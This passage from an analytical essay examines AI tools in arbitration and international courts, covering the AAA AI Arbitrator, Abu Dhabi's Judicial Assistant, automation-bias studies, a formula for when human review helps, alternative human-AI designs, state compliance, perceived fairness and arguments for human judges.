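The association's website gives a time saving of 20–25%, while Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a saving of 40–50%. *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Akin Gump, gives both figures and explains that the first comes from trials, while the second is a projection for a typical low-value case. The association claims cost savings of 35–45%, also based on early testing.

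Neither time figure describes completed disputes. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, four months after its launch, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association's web page lists six prizes and nominations for the tool but not the number of cases it has helped decide.

The association expanded the tool anyway, announcing the Resolution Simulator in March 2026. The simulator gives one party a non-binding decision in a construction dispute, based only on that party's submissions. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), it uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. Parties can therefore rehearse against something close to the real decision-maker, as lawyers had expected them to do with their own models. This is at least fairer than private rehearsal, since both sides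 can use the simulator.

Later in the year the association opened the AI Arbitrator to commercial cases that depend on documents. On its page, the association now claims the same savings for construction and commercial cases, although the early results came from construction. It has published a plan to add disputes between health insurers and the hospitals and doctors they pay next, and then, gradually, multi-party and cross-border cases. Disputes between states and foreign investors are much further away, because they usually involve live witnesses and enormous sums, and the state might object to every stage.

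### Abu Dhabi's Judicial Assistant

Abu Dhabi has moved faster, starting with criminal cases. In September 2026 its Judicial Department launched the first phase of an AI platform for the courts. WAM (2026), the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, reports that a tool called Judicial Assistant analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts a judgment that refers to legislation and precedents. The recommendation does not bind the judge, who makes the final decision. The department plans to complete the platform over 18 months, extending it to civil cases and adding live translation and software to detect forged documents.

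The AI Arbitrator and Judicial Assistant both give a draft to a person who may reject it. However, both sides must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, whereas the Abu Dhabi announcement describes no way for a defendant to refuse the use of Judicial Assistant. Judicial Assistant also serves both the public prosecution and the criminal courts. If a prosecutor follows its recommendation to charge someone and a judge then consults the same tool, its second recommendation is hardly an independent check on the first.

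The department has published no figures on accuracy or how often judges depart from the recommendations. India's draft court regulations are much stricter about criminal cases. They would bar courts from using AI to assess a person's risk for bail or to judge a witness's credibility, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, which reports a speech by India's former chief justice, D. Y. Chandrachud.

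### How people use a machine's advice

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine, because researchers there can often establish the right answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the effect, but wrong suggestions still misled experts on many scans they would probably have classified correctly alone.

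Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Arbitrators may be less susceptible, because they have more time than a radiologist reading many scans and they hear argument from both sides. But an AI-drafted award comes with pages of fluent reasons, which may make it harder to resist than a number on a screen.

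Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which Verfassungsblog calls discounting bias. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied US judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so the results depend heavily on who does the reviewing.

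*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial that gave a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, risk scores for bail decisions. The scores did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but replacing the judge with the scores or with an LLM of that time would have made the decisions worse.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people were stronger than the AI and worse where the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds for adjudication, human review will be most useful while the AI is weak and may become harmful once the AI is better than the reviewer.

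Verfassungsblog reports that training and warnings do little to reduce either bias. Heavy workloads probably make the problem worse. Sir Geoffrey Vos said in his Sydney lecture that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions, pressure of time and money "will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations" (Legal Cheek, *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*, 2026).

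Some errors are also hard to see. Chandrachud described tribunal orders that cited real Supreme Court judgments but attributed invented passages to them. He said a reader can discover in 30 seconds that a case does not exist, whereas "a real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass every casual check". Software can catch invented passages by comparing every quotation with the official text, and an institution should run that check before the draft reaches the arbitrator. The arbitrator would then have more time to look for mistakes the check cannot find, such as a weak argument or a fact given too much weight.

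### When review makes the result worse

Whether review improves a decision depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of those errors the reviewer corrects, and how often the reviewer changes a correct draft into a wrong one. For example, if the AI errs in 4% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, 2% of cases remain wrong. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 3% of the correct drafts, which make up 96% of cases, that adds errors in another 2.88%. The final error rate is then 4.88%, which is worse than the 4% rate without review.

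In general, if the AI errs in a fraction *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors and wrongly changes a fraction *w* of the correct drafts, then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review helps only if the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*w*.

| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct drafts wrongly changed | Final error rate | Effect of review |
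|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 3% | 4.88% | Worse |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 3.92% | Slightly better |
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 2.96% | Better |
| 4% | 75% | 3% | 3.88% | Slightly better |
| 10% | 50% | 3% | 7.70% | Better |
| 1% | 50% | 3% | 3.47% | Much worse |

Any one of three changes to the first row would reverse the result: the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 2.1% of correct drafts, the reviewer catches more than 72% of the errors, or the AI's error rate is above 5.7%. If the AI erred in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who still caught half the errors would reduce errors overall only by wrongly changing fewer than about one in 200 correct drafts.

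Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Reading an award is a different task, but an arbitrator who has approved 99 good drafts is unlikely to read the hundredth as suspiciously as the first.

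The formula treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who introduces several small mistakes but catches a misplaced decimal point in a billion-dollar award is probably still worth having. The formula also works only for questions that have a right answer, so the experiment with opposite drafts is more useful for a question such as genocidal intent.

An institution can estimate how often a reviewer catches errors, and how often they wrongly change correct drafts, by adding test drafts to training sessions, some correct and some with planted errors. With 100 planted errors, it would learn the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. To show that the rate of wrongful changes is below 2%, a reviewer would have to check about 150 correct drafts without wrongly changing any.

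Counting how often reviewers change the draft is much easier but can mislead. In the first row of the table, the reviewer changes 4.88% of all drafts, which suggests active supervision, but 59% of those changes turn a correct result into a wrong one. A very low rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them. From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule it but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

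Courts have begun to examine whether human involvement in automated decisions is meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies on it heavily. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. Neither ruling concerned arbitration, but a party challenging an award that AI drafted and an arbitrator signed could use similar reasoning.

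### Losing the skill to check

In a November 2026 speech on AI and the legal profession, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, linked automation bias to training. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he said that this bias becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more reliable, and that the human in the loop may gradually become a rubber stamp.

Sales's second argument concerned how lawyers acquire judgement. They read 50 cases and begin to sense which ones matter, or they make bad points and find out why they are bad. Hilborne's *Sales* (2026) quotes him as saying that "critical faculties will atrophy" if judges stop researching and writing because machines do it for them. Courts would then require a human to check every AI judgment while removing the training that makes a human able to do so. He suggested teaching some lawyers and judges without AI, and investing much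 more heavily in a smaller group who would supervise it. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports his view that the greater long-term danger is that people "gradually lose the ability to know" whether the machine is wrong.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that this can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% a few months after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If a reviewer's catch rate fell by a similar proportion, from 50% to 40%, the final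 error rate in the first row of the table would rise from 4.88% to 5.28%.

International adjudication is particularly exposed to this problem. Few people decide these cases, and many of them learned the work as staff lawyers at a court or as secretaries to a tribunal. They prepared research papers and summaries of evidence, the tasks that institutions will hand to AI first. But AI could also make it easier to practise. A trainee could draft an award on an old file, compare it with the real one, and use software to find what the draft had missed. This is compatible with Sales's proposal, provided that the trainee writes first.

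### Better ways to combine a human and an AI

Having a person review an AI draft is only one way to combine human and machine judgement, and it probably gives the machine the most influence and the least visible responsibility. Other arrangements change who commits to an answer first.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, human reviews | Fast and cheap | The draft shapes the reviewer's view |
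| Human decides, then sees the AI's answer | The human's first view is independent | Saves less time |
| Human drafts, AI criticises | Finds omissions and contradictions | False objections can spoil a good draft |
| Human and AI decide separately | Disagreement reveals doubtful cases | Costs more than a single human decision |
| AI decides, human hears appeals | The losing party looks for the errors | Depends on that party's lawyers and money |

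#### The human decides first

Dame Victoria Sharp gave a strong reason for judges to reach their own view before they read an AI draft. According to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she said a judge's independence requires freedom from "hidden dependencies that shape the answer" before the judge has finished reasoning. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, tested the effect of this order by asking people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong AI advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement.

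People may resist this method. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), 199 people made decisions with AI help. Some had to take an extra step first, such as giving their own answer or waiting for the AI's. They relied less on wrong advice than participants who simply saw the AI's answer with an explanation, but the designs that helped them most were the ones they liked least.

The judges' Notes at the ICJ are a version of this method without AI. If the court ever used an AI draft, it should withhold the draft from the judges until they had finished their Notes, because fifteen judges who started from the same draft would provide much less than fifteen independent checks on it.

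A tribunal that decides before it sees the AI's answer can still save some time. The Colombian judge who used a chatbot worked much faster even though he wrote every sentence himself. A tribunal could also write only a page first, giving the result on each issue and the main reason for it.

#### The AI as critic

In this design the tribunal writes the award and the AI criticises it. The AI can look for an argument that the award does not address, a finding that contradicts an exhibit or an arithmetic error. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people who read AI-written criticisms of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws in it. Models have improved greatly since then. But AI critics also invent problems, and a tribunal that accepts a false objection makes the mistake that the formula counts as *w*.

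Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, its arbitration court already examines every draft award before the tribunal signs it. The court may require changes of form. It may also draw attention to points of substance, but the tribunal remains free to decide them. An AI critic could review drafts in the same way for institutions that cannot afford such a court.

The instruction given to the AI matters as much as the timing. By his own account, the arbitrator in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* also turned to AI after he had decided, but he asked it for authorities supporting his award. Asking for the strongest case against the award would have been more useful, and an invented citation in the reply would have been much less dangerous because it would not have gone straight into the award's text.

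#### Two independent decisions

A human and an AI can each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the human issues the decision, and if they disagree, a third person hears the case. Suppose there are two possible results, the AI errs in 4% of cases and the human in 6%, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in 0.24% of cases, and they will disagree in about 9.5%. Even if the third person gets a quarter of those harder cases wrong, the final error rate is only 2.6%.

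As with a panel of models, the benefit depends on the human and the AI making independent errors. If the human is wrong in every case where the AI is, they will agree on the wrong answer in 4% of cases, and the final error rate will be 4.5%, higher than for the AI alone. A human arbitrator who prepared the case with the same model, or who learned the law from the same few textbooks, will share some of its mistakes. The process is also expensive, because the human does the full job and a third person repeats it in nearly a tenth of cases, so it makes more sense for a $5 billion claim than for a $25,000 one.

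#### Human review on appeal

Lord Sales suggested that AI might decide some cases at first instance, subject to review by a human court. He mentioned regulatory, planning and welfare decisions as possibilities, and said that serious criminal cases were plainly different. European Court of Human Rights case law already allows specialist administrative bodies to make decisions if courts supervise them properly.

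One advantage of this arrangement over routine review is that the losing party studies the decision closely and tells the court where it went wrong. It works badly for people who cannot afford an appeal or do not realise they have grounds for one. It also does not fit present international arbitration, which normally offers no appeal on the law. Parties who wanted AI to decide first would need to agree on a human appeal tribunal with power to correct the decision on its merits.

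#### A record of changes

Under any of these designs, the institution should keep the AI's draft, the final decision and a short reason for each difference between their results. The institution could then tell the parties whether the tribunal followed the AI's advice, as Fikfak and Helfer recommend. Chandrachud wants courts to record every use of AI. The association could start by giving both parties in AI Arbitrator cases the draft award and the final one.

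The first objection is that drafts are part of a tribunal's secret deliberations. The second is that a losing party would use an unchanged draft as evidence of improper delegation, so arbitrators might make cosmetic changes to look diligent, or substantive ones that the case did not need. A good compromise would be for the institution to store the drafts under seal, open them only if a court orders it, and publish how often its arbitrators changed the winner or the amount. It could also publish the results of its planted-error tests, so that the parties could judge whether those changes were likely to be improvements.

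## Acceptance, accountability and the right to a human judge

Some objections to letting AI decide international disputes do not depend on how well it decides, so a more accurate model would not necessarily answer them. Even if an arbitral institution published enough test results to convince everyone that its AI decides as well as a good tribunal, a government that lost might still refuse to obey the ruling. Its citizens might find nobody to hold responsible for a mistake, and a prisoner might object that no machine should have judged the case at all.

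### Why governments obey a court that cannot force them

The ICJ has no police and cannot seize a government's money, so a government that loses largely decides for itself whether to comply. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991.

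Open defiance of that kind is unusual. Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in Anarchy*, put the rate of compliance with ICJ judgments at about 68%. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, found that states had substantially, if imperfectly, complied with almost all of the later judgments studied. The measured rate depends heavily on how a researcher counts late or partial compliance. Both findings also come from cases that states had agreed, in some form, to let human judges decide, so they cannot show how often states would comply with an AI judge's decisions.

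A losing government may attack the judges and comply anyway. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula, an oil-rich area that Nigeria controlled, to Cameroon. Nigeria objected that the court's French president and its British and German judges came from former colonial powers with a stake in the dispute. But it withdrew its troops in 2006, after talks led by the UN secretary-general, and completed the handover in 2008.

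An investor who wins an award has more leverage than a state that wins at the ICJ, because the investor can ask courts in many countries to seize the losing state's property. But state immunity protects embassies, military equipment and most central bank reserves, so payment still depends heavily on the government. In 2013 Argentina settled five awards, the oldest from 2005, for about $500 million in bonds, roughly a quarter less than it owed. Spain has resisted paying more than twenty awards to investors in renewable energy. Russia had paid nothing on the $50 billion Yukos awards when the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its last challenge in October 2025. These cases are notorious, but other states pay or settle quietly, which makes an overall payment rate hard to calculate.

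Companies comply more readily. In a 2008 survey by Queen Mary University of London and PricewaterhouseCoopers, 84% of corporate lawyers said that the losing side honoured the award voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their arbitrations. Courts enforce those awards, so a company that distrusts an AI arbitrator has little to gain by refusing to pay unless it can get the award set aside.

### Whether obedience depends on the judge

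Ginsburg and McAdams argue that courts can influence states without force or legitimacy, by telling both sides what to expect. Suppose that two states claim an island worth 10 to whichever holds it, and that each would lose 20 in a fight. A state that expects the other to insist on its claim should give way, because it would lose 20 by insisting too and nothing by giving way. The danger is that each expects the other to give way, so both insist and they fight. A judgment removes that danger by leading both to expect the winner to insist. The loser then does best by obeying, even if it thinks the judges were wrong.

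If each government expected the other to follow the result, an AI system or a coin toss would work as well as a human judge. This is the best reason to think two states could accept an AI decision on a minor boundary that both want to settle. In 1994 Libya gave up the Aouzou Strip, a desert territory it had fought Chad over, within four months of losing its case at the ICJ.

The argument works less well when the losing state has no reason to fear a war. The United States could ignore Nicaragua at little military risk, and The Gambia poses no military threat to Myanmar. In such cases the court depends on other governments and the losing state's own citizens believing that the court's decision deserves respect. Even in the island example, a losing government that can tell its voters the software malfunctioned has an excuse to resist, and its neighbour can no longer be sure that it will give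 way.

### The say that states have in who judges them

The ICJ can claim respect partly because the states it judges choose its members. EJIL: Talk!'s *First Among Equals* (2026) explains that they elect a third of the bench every three years. The judges elect a president, who breaks tied votes. A government that loses a case can therefore vote on five seats within three years, though it cannot change the judgment.

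A party with no national on the bench can also appoint an ad hoc judge. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, The Gambia chose Navi Pillay, a South African former UN human rights chief, and Myanmar chose the German scholar Claus Kreß. Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia appointed in its genocide case against Yugoslavia, wrote that an ad hoc judge should make sure the bench fully considers every relevant argument for the appointing party, without becoming that party's advocate.

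Some states have demanded even more control. Canada and the United States took their dispute over the Gulf of Maine to the court in 1981 on the understanding that a five-judge chamber acceptable to both would hear it. If they did not get the chamber they wanted, their treaty allowed them to go instead to arbitration, where each side normally appoints one arbitrator.

States could have a comparable say over AI. The General Assembly could vote on which systems the court may use, and each party could appoint a person to inspect the system and argue about its draft. But under the ICJ's Statute, the electors should also ensure that the bench represents the world's main legal systems. A single model cannot convincingly represent them all, and governments may doubt that a panel of models from three companies would do any better.

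### How fair people find AI judges

Psychologists have found that people accept a decision against them more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans think an AI judge can provide a fair procedure. Each participant read a story in which John Smith went to arbitration for a $2,500 camera refund, sought bail on a drug charge, or sought a light sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story.

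The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

| Change to the story | Effect on rating, all three stories (1,710 people, 2020) | Effect on rating, bail story only (5,086 people, 2021) |
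|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Anyone can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing and understandable reasoning together added about 0.6 points, enough that participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. This comparison does not support using an AI judge at the ICJ, where the human judges already hold hearings and publish hundreds of paragraphs of reasons. It is more relevant to small arbitrations with no hearing and to human rights courts, where one judge can reject a complaint on written documents alone.

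The kind of case affected the ratings more than the kind of judge did. Participants rated the human arbitrator in the camera story 3.6 on average, lower than the 4.4 they gave the algorithm in the sentencing story. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration itself. Using an algorithm lowered ratings somewhat more in the sentencing story than in the camera story, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

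Chen and colleagues also examined why people preferred the human. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the belief that the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and the feeling that John had a chance to speak for 2%. If these estimates are right, more than half of the gap comes from opinions about competence, which should change as people see AI perform well. The estimates assume that nothing else about the participants shaped both their beliefs and their fairness ratings, which the researchers could not test.

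### What closes the gap

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the gap and found that it closes once a human is involved. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and added a human judge who reads an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. This eliminated the gap even when the judge barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), the announcement of a talk on the same project, reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants to begin with.

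A smaller experiment found the same pattern. The 264 participants in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) rated AI judges less fair than human judges, but rated a human and an AI working together much like a human alone.

These results are evidence that people accept human review, but they do not show that the review catches mistakes or protects the parties. The 2026 study warns of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad automated process look respectable. An institution could win public acceptance by paying someone to sign AI drafts unread, and the surveys would not detect this.

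In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) studied public decisions such as university admissions. They found that reasons tailored to the person raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap between them. An LLM can easily write tailored reasons, but these may not be the ones that produced its decision, and people may find the decision fairer only because the reasons are well written.

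Opinion surveys are less consistent than the experiments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, though members of ethnic and racial minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a German survey of 71 possible uses of AI in which people saw deciding legal cases as risky and of little benefit to society. By contrast, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. These findings do not necessarily conflict, since people can find a tool useful and still fear what it might do to them.

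### Arbitration users and governments

In White & Case's *The path forward* (2025), a survey with Queen Mary University of London, lawyers and companies that use international arbitration broadly accepted tribunals' use of AI for administrative tasks but strongly resisted it for tasks that call for discretion and judgement. The survey received 2,402 questionnaire responses and included 117 interviews. Al Fatayri (2026), in *Possibility for AI Arbitrators to Replace Human Arbitrators*, reports similar caution among 29 practitioners, too few to support firm conclusions about the profession.

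Arbitrators have an obvious interest in whether parties will accept AI arbitrators. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes an American survey in which no arbitrator admitted to using AI to draft awards. One arbitrator said, "The parties have bargained for those reasons, not for AI's." That fairly describes what a party buys when it appoints a person, but a party might prefer something cheaper. The number of parties that choose an AI arbitrator when they have a real choice will be better evidence of what parties want.

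Almost none of this research tests governments. A foreign ministry that loses a case asks its lawyers whether it can resist the ruling, how other states will react, and whether voters will punish it for giving way, rather than how fair the procedure felt. Only the question about voters resembles what the experiments measured, and even there the participants were reading about John Smith and his camera, not a dispute between states.

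Researchers could tell voters in several countries that an international court had ruled against their government in a border dispute, randomly describe the judges as human, AI or a combination, and ask whether the government should comply. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference in support for compliance would take about 1,600 people per version in each country. Officials would be harder to recruit, but legal advisers from different ministries could take part in a simulated case with a real incentive to win. Without such tests, predictions about whether governments would obey an AI judge are largely guesses.

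### Who answers for a wrong decision

When people ask who is accountable for an AI judgment, they may want someone to compensate the victim of a mistake, someone to punish for misconduct, or someone to explain the decision and face criticism. Human judges provide compensation much less often than people may assume. Under England's Arbitration Act, arbitrators are not liable for their decisions unless they acted in bad faith, and the ICSID Convention gives arbitrators immunity from legal proceedings. A state that loses a case at the ICJ because the judges made a mistake gets no money from them. The judges have diplomatic privileges, and one can be dismissed only if all the others agree that they no longer meet the conditions for holding office.

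Human judges are occasionally punished for misconduct. In 2022 the arbitrator Gonzalo Stampa ordered Malaysia to pay almost $15 billion to people who claimed to be heirs of the Sultan of Sulu, although a court in Madrid had already annulled his appointment. In 2024 a Spanish court convicted him of contempt, sentenced him to six months in prison and banned him from acting as an arbitrator for a year. A court cannot imprison an AI model, but it could punish a person who tampered with one.

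Judges also answer for their decisions in public. States can decline to re-elect an ICJ judge, although a judge who wants a second term also has a reason to please them. This accountability may be one reason to want, as Posner did, "a human to flip the coin" in a very close case. Public argument about a decision is valuable even when nobody can reverse the decision. The six dissents in the Rohingya case gave lawyers specific arguments to debate, and the next court to hear a genocide claim will have to deal with them.

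In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Michael Shull, partly because he had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child over Christmas. The toss was fair, but parties expect a judge to take responsibility for choosing. In close cases, human judges normally do choose, but then write as though the law had left little room for doubt. An institution could run an AI system many times and report that 52% of the runs favoured the claimant. That would show how close the case was far more openly than most judgments do, but nobody would have taken responsibility for the choice.

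An institution that uses AI should decide in advance who will answer for each kind of failure. Brazil's rules for judges, for example, leave a gap. According to Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, judges who use a commercial LLM are personally and entirely responsible for the decision, but they have no equivalent liability when they use the court's approved tools. Judges will probably rely most on the approved tools, so the court that approved them needs to take responsibility.

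For an arbitral institution, this could mean naming the official who approved the system and paying for a new hearing before humans if a party proves a serious error. If 4% of its AI awards needed new hearings and each hearing cost $50,000, the institution would have to charge an extra $2,000 per case to cover them. That is negligible in a $5 million dispute but 8% of a $25,000 claim. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

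### A judge who could stand in the dock

Some people would object to an AI judge even if it were accurate and popular, and its owner paid for every mistake. The idea that machines should not rule over people is older than LLMs. In *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial*, Zaradkiewicz cites the 1947 constitution of the German state of Bremen, which places human beings above technology and machines.

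Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give the most precise version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, arguing that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison is subject to the same criminal law and could one day be a defendant. This gives the judge a reason to take the punishment seriously and makes the judge the defendant's equal. An AI system can't go to prison, so it wouldn't be the defendant's equal in this way.

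International judges sometimes face trial themselves, which puts them in the same position as the people who appear in court. In 2016 Turkish police jailed Aydın Sefa Akay, a judge at the UN court that completes the work of the Rwanda and Yugoslavia war crimes tribunals. A Turkish court convicted him of belonging to a terrorist organisation. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in 2024.

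Another argument for human judges is that they have a conscience. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues for a judge who can see where the legal logic leads and say, "I cannot do this. There must be another way." A defendant facing life in prison has good reason to want such a judge, since the criminal law has long left some room for mercy.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there is a general right to a human decision and argues that people have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision. Prejudiced human judges have harmed many defendants, and someone who would get a fairer result from software gains little from knowing that a human judge could in theory swap places with them. Such a swap is also unlikely in practice. Few Strasbourg judges will ever be asylum seekers, and no male judge will ever need an abortion. Brennan-Marquez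 and Henderson could answer that equality before the law matters even when a swap is unlikely, but the less likely it is, the less reason it gives a judge to be careful.

Delay is a more practical problem for the objection. The European Court of Human Rights had about 60,000 pending applications at the end of 2024, and a prisoner may serve the whole sentence before a judge rules on cell conditions. The right to a human judge protects applicants much less when the ruling comes after the harm is over. The court could offer such applicants a quick AI recommendation that the government agrees to follow unless it asks for a human ruling. Applicants would also keep the right to a human ruling.

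### Where the parties are states or companies

The argument that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place mostly fails in disputes between states, because no judge could be a state, lose a province or be ordered to pay $5.9 billion. A company also suffers no indignity when a machine decides who must pay for a late delivery. Its managers may be angry, but they chose the procedure and could have chosen another. Paar (2026) argues that AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in democratic societies. That is a serious objection to AI in national courts, where citizens can't opt out, but arbitral tribunals have no such role and only decide disputes between parties who agreed to use them.

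Conscience also matters less where a state has agreed to judgment under a treaty. But a case between states can still decide what happens to individuals. The Rohingya are the clearest example. Most people who lived on the Bakassi peninsula also regarded themselves as Nigerian when the judgment put them in Cameroon. Both groups had a better claim to a human judge than the governments involved. It would be sensible to consider the people who will live with the decision as well as the parties to the case. A dispute between two governments over fishing quotas or an unpaid loan would be easier to hand to AI than one over a populated border area.

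### Cost, consent and democratic choice

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a speech in Edinburgh, Sir Geoffrey Vos predicted that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions because they would be quicker and cheaper. His example was compensation for personal injury, for which the French legal think tank Le Club des Juristes has also proposed using AI. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, he told an audience in Sydney that people were likely to accept machine decisions on small disputes at first instance. He saw no apparent reason of principle why competent commercial parties should not agree to an AI arbitrator.

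Vos makes informed consent a condition because a final judicial decision is a person's last chance to challenge how the state has treated them. He thinks people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open" and after careful debate and legislation. He would keep humans for final appeals about basic rights and for developing legal principles. By these criteria, the ICJ should keep its human judges, because all its judgments are final and many develop the law.

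His forecast is hard to reconcile with his condition. He expects parties' acceptance of machine decisions to "rapidly become automatic", but a person who clicks "agree" because the alternative costs more than the claim is worth has not made much of a choice. Governments and large companies have lawyers to explain what they are giving up, but a poor state might still accept an AI tribunal mainly because it cannot afford years of argument before a human one. Its opponent could make the choice freer by offering to pay for human arbitrators.

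Lord Briggs thinks lawyers have no right to settle whether AI should replace judges. He called this a "democratic question" because it depends on what the public will accept and pay for. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle from eBay, but would want a human if they stood to lose their liberty, home, children or solvency. He expects the line between these cases to move over time. He also notes that judges swear an oath to do justice, whereas a few mainly American companies own the AI platforms and owe no loyalty to the United Kingdom. A government about to litigate against the United States has even more reason to worry about this.

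Briggs's distinction between small and large disputes does not fit international law well. Malaysia and Singapore disputed Pedra Branca, an island about the size of a football pitch, for almost three decades before the ICJ awarded it to Singapore in 2008. An arbitration over a power station may involve far more money but interest few people outside the two companies. For states, the political attention a dispute attracts is a better guide than its monetary value to whether the public would want human judges.

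It is also unclear which public should choose. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, whether or not its government faces free elections. In an investor-state case, the government consents to arbitration and taxpayers pay any award against the state, often without having heard of the arbitration clause. A parliament could require its own approval before the government agrees to an AI tribunal, and could insist on human judges wherever the decision would affect people's homes or nationality. The residents of a disputed territory might still disagree with the rest of the country, which would outvote them in a national referendum. The government could let them vote separately on the procedure before agreeing to it.

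## Estimating how long the case for human judges will last

Treaties and long contracts can stay in force for decades, so a government writing a dispute clause today needs to know how long each reason for human judges is likely to hold. A single date for all five reasons would be misleading because AI developers release stronger models every few months and arbitral institutions rewrite their rules every few years, while states have never amended the ICJ's Statute.

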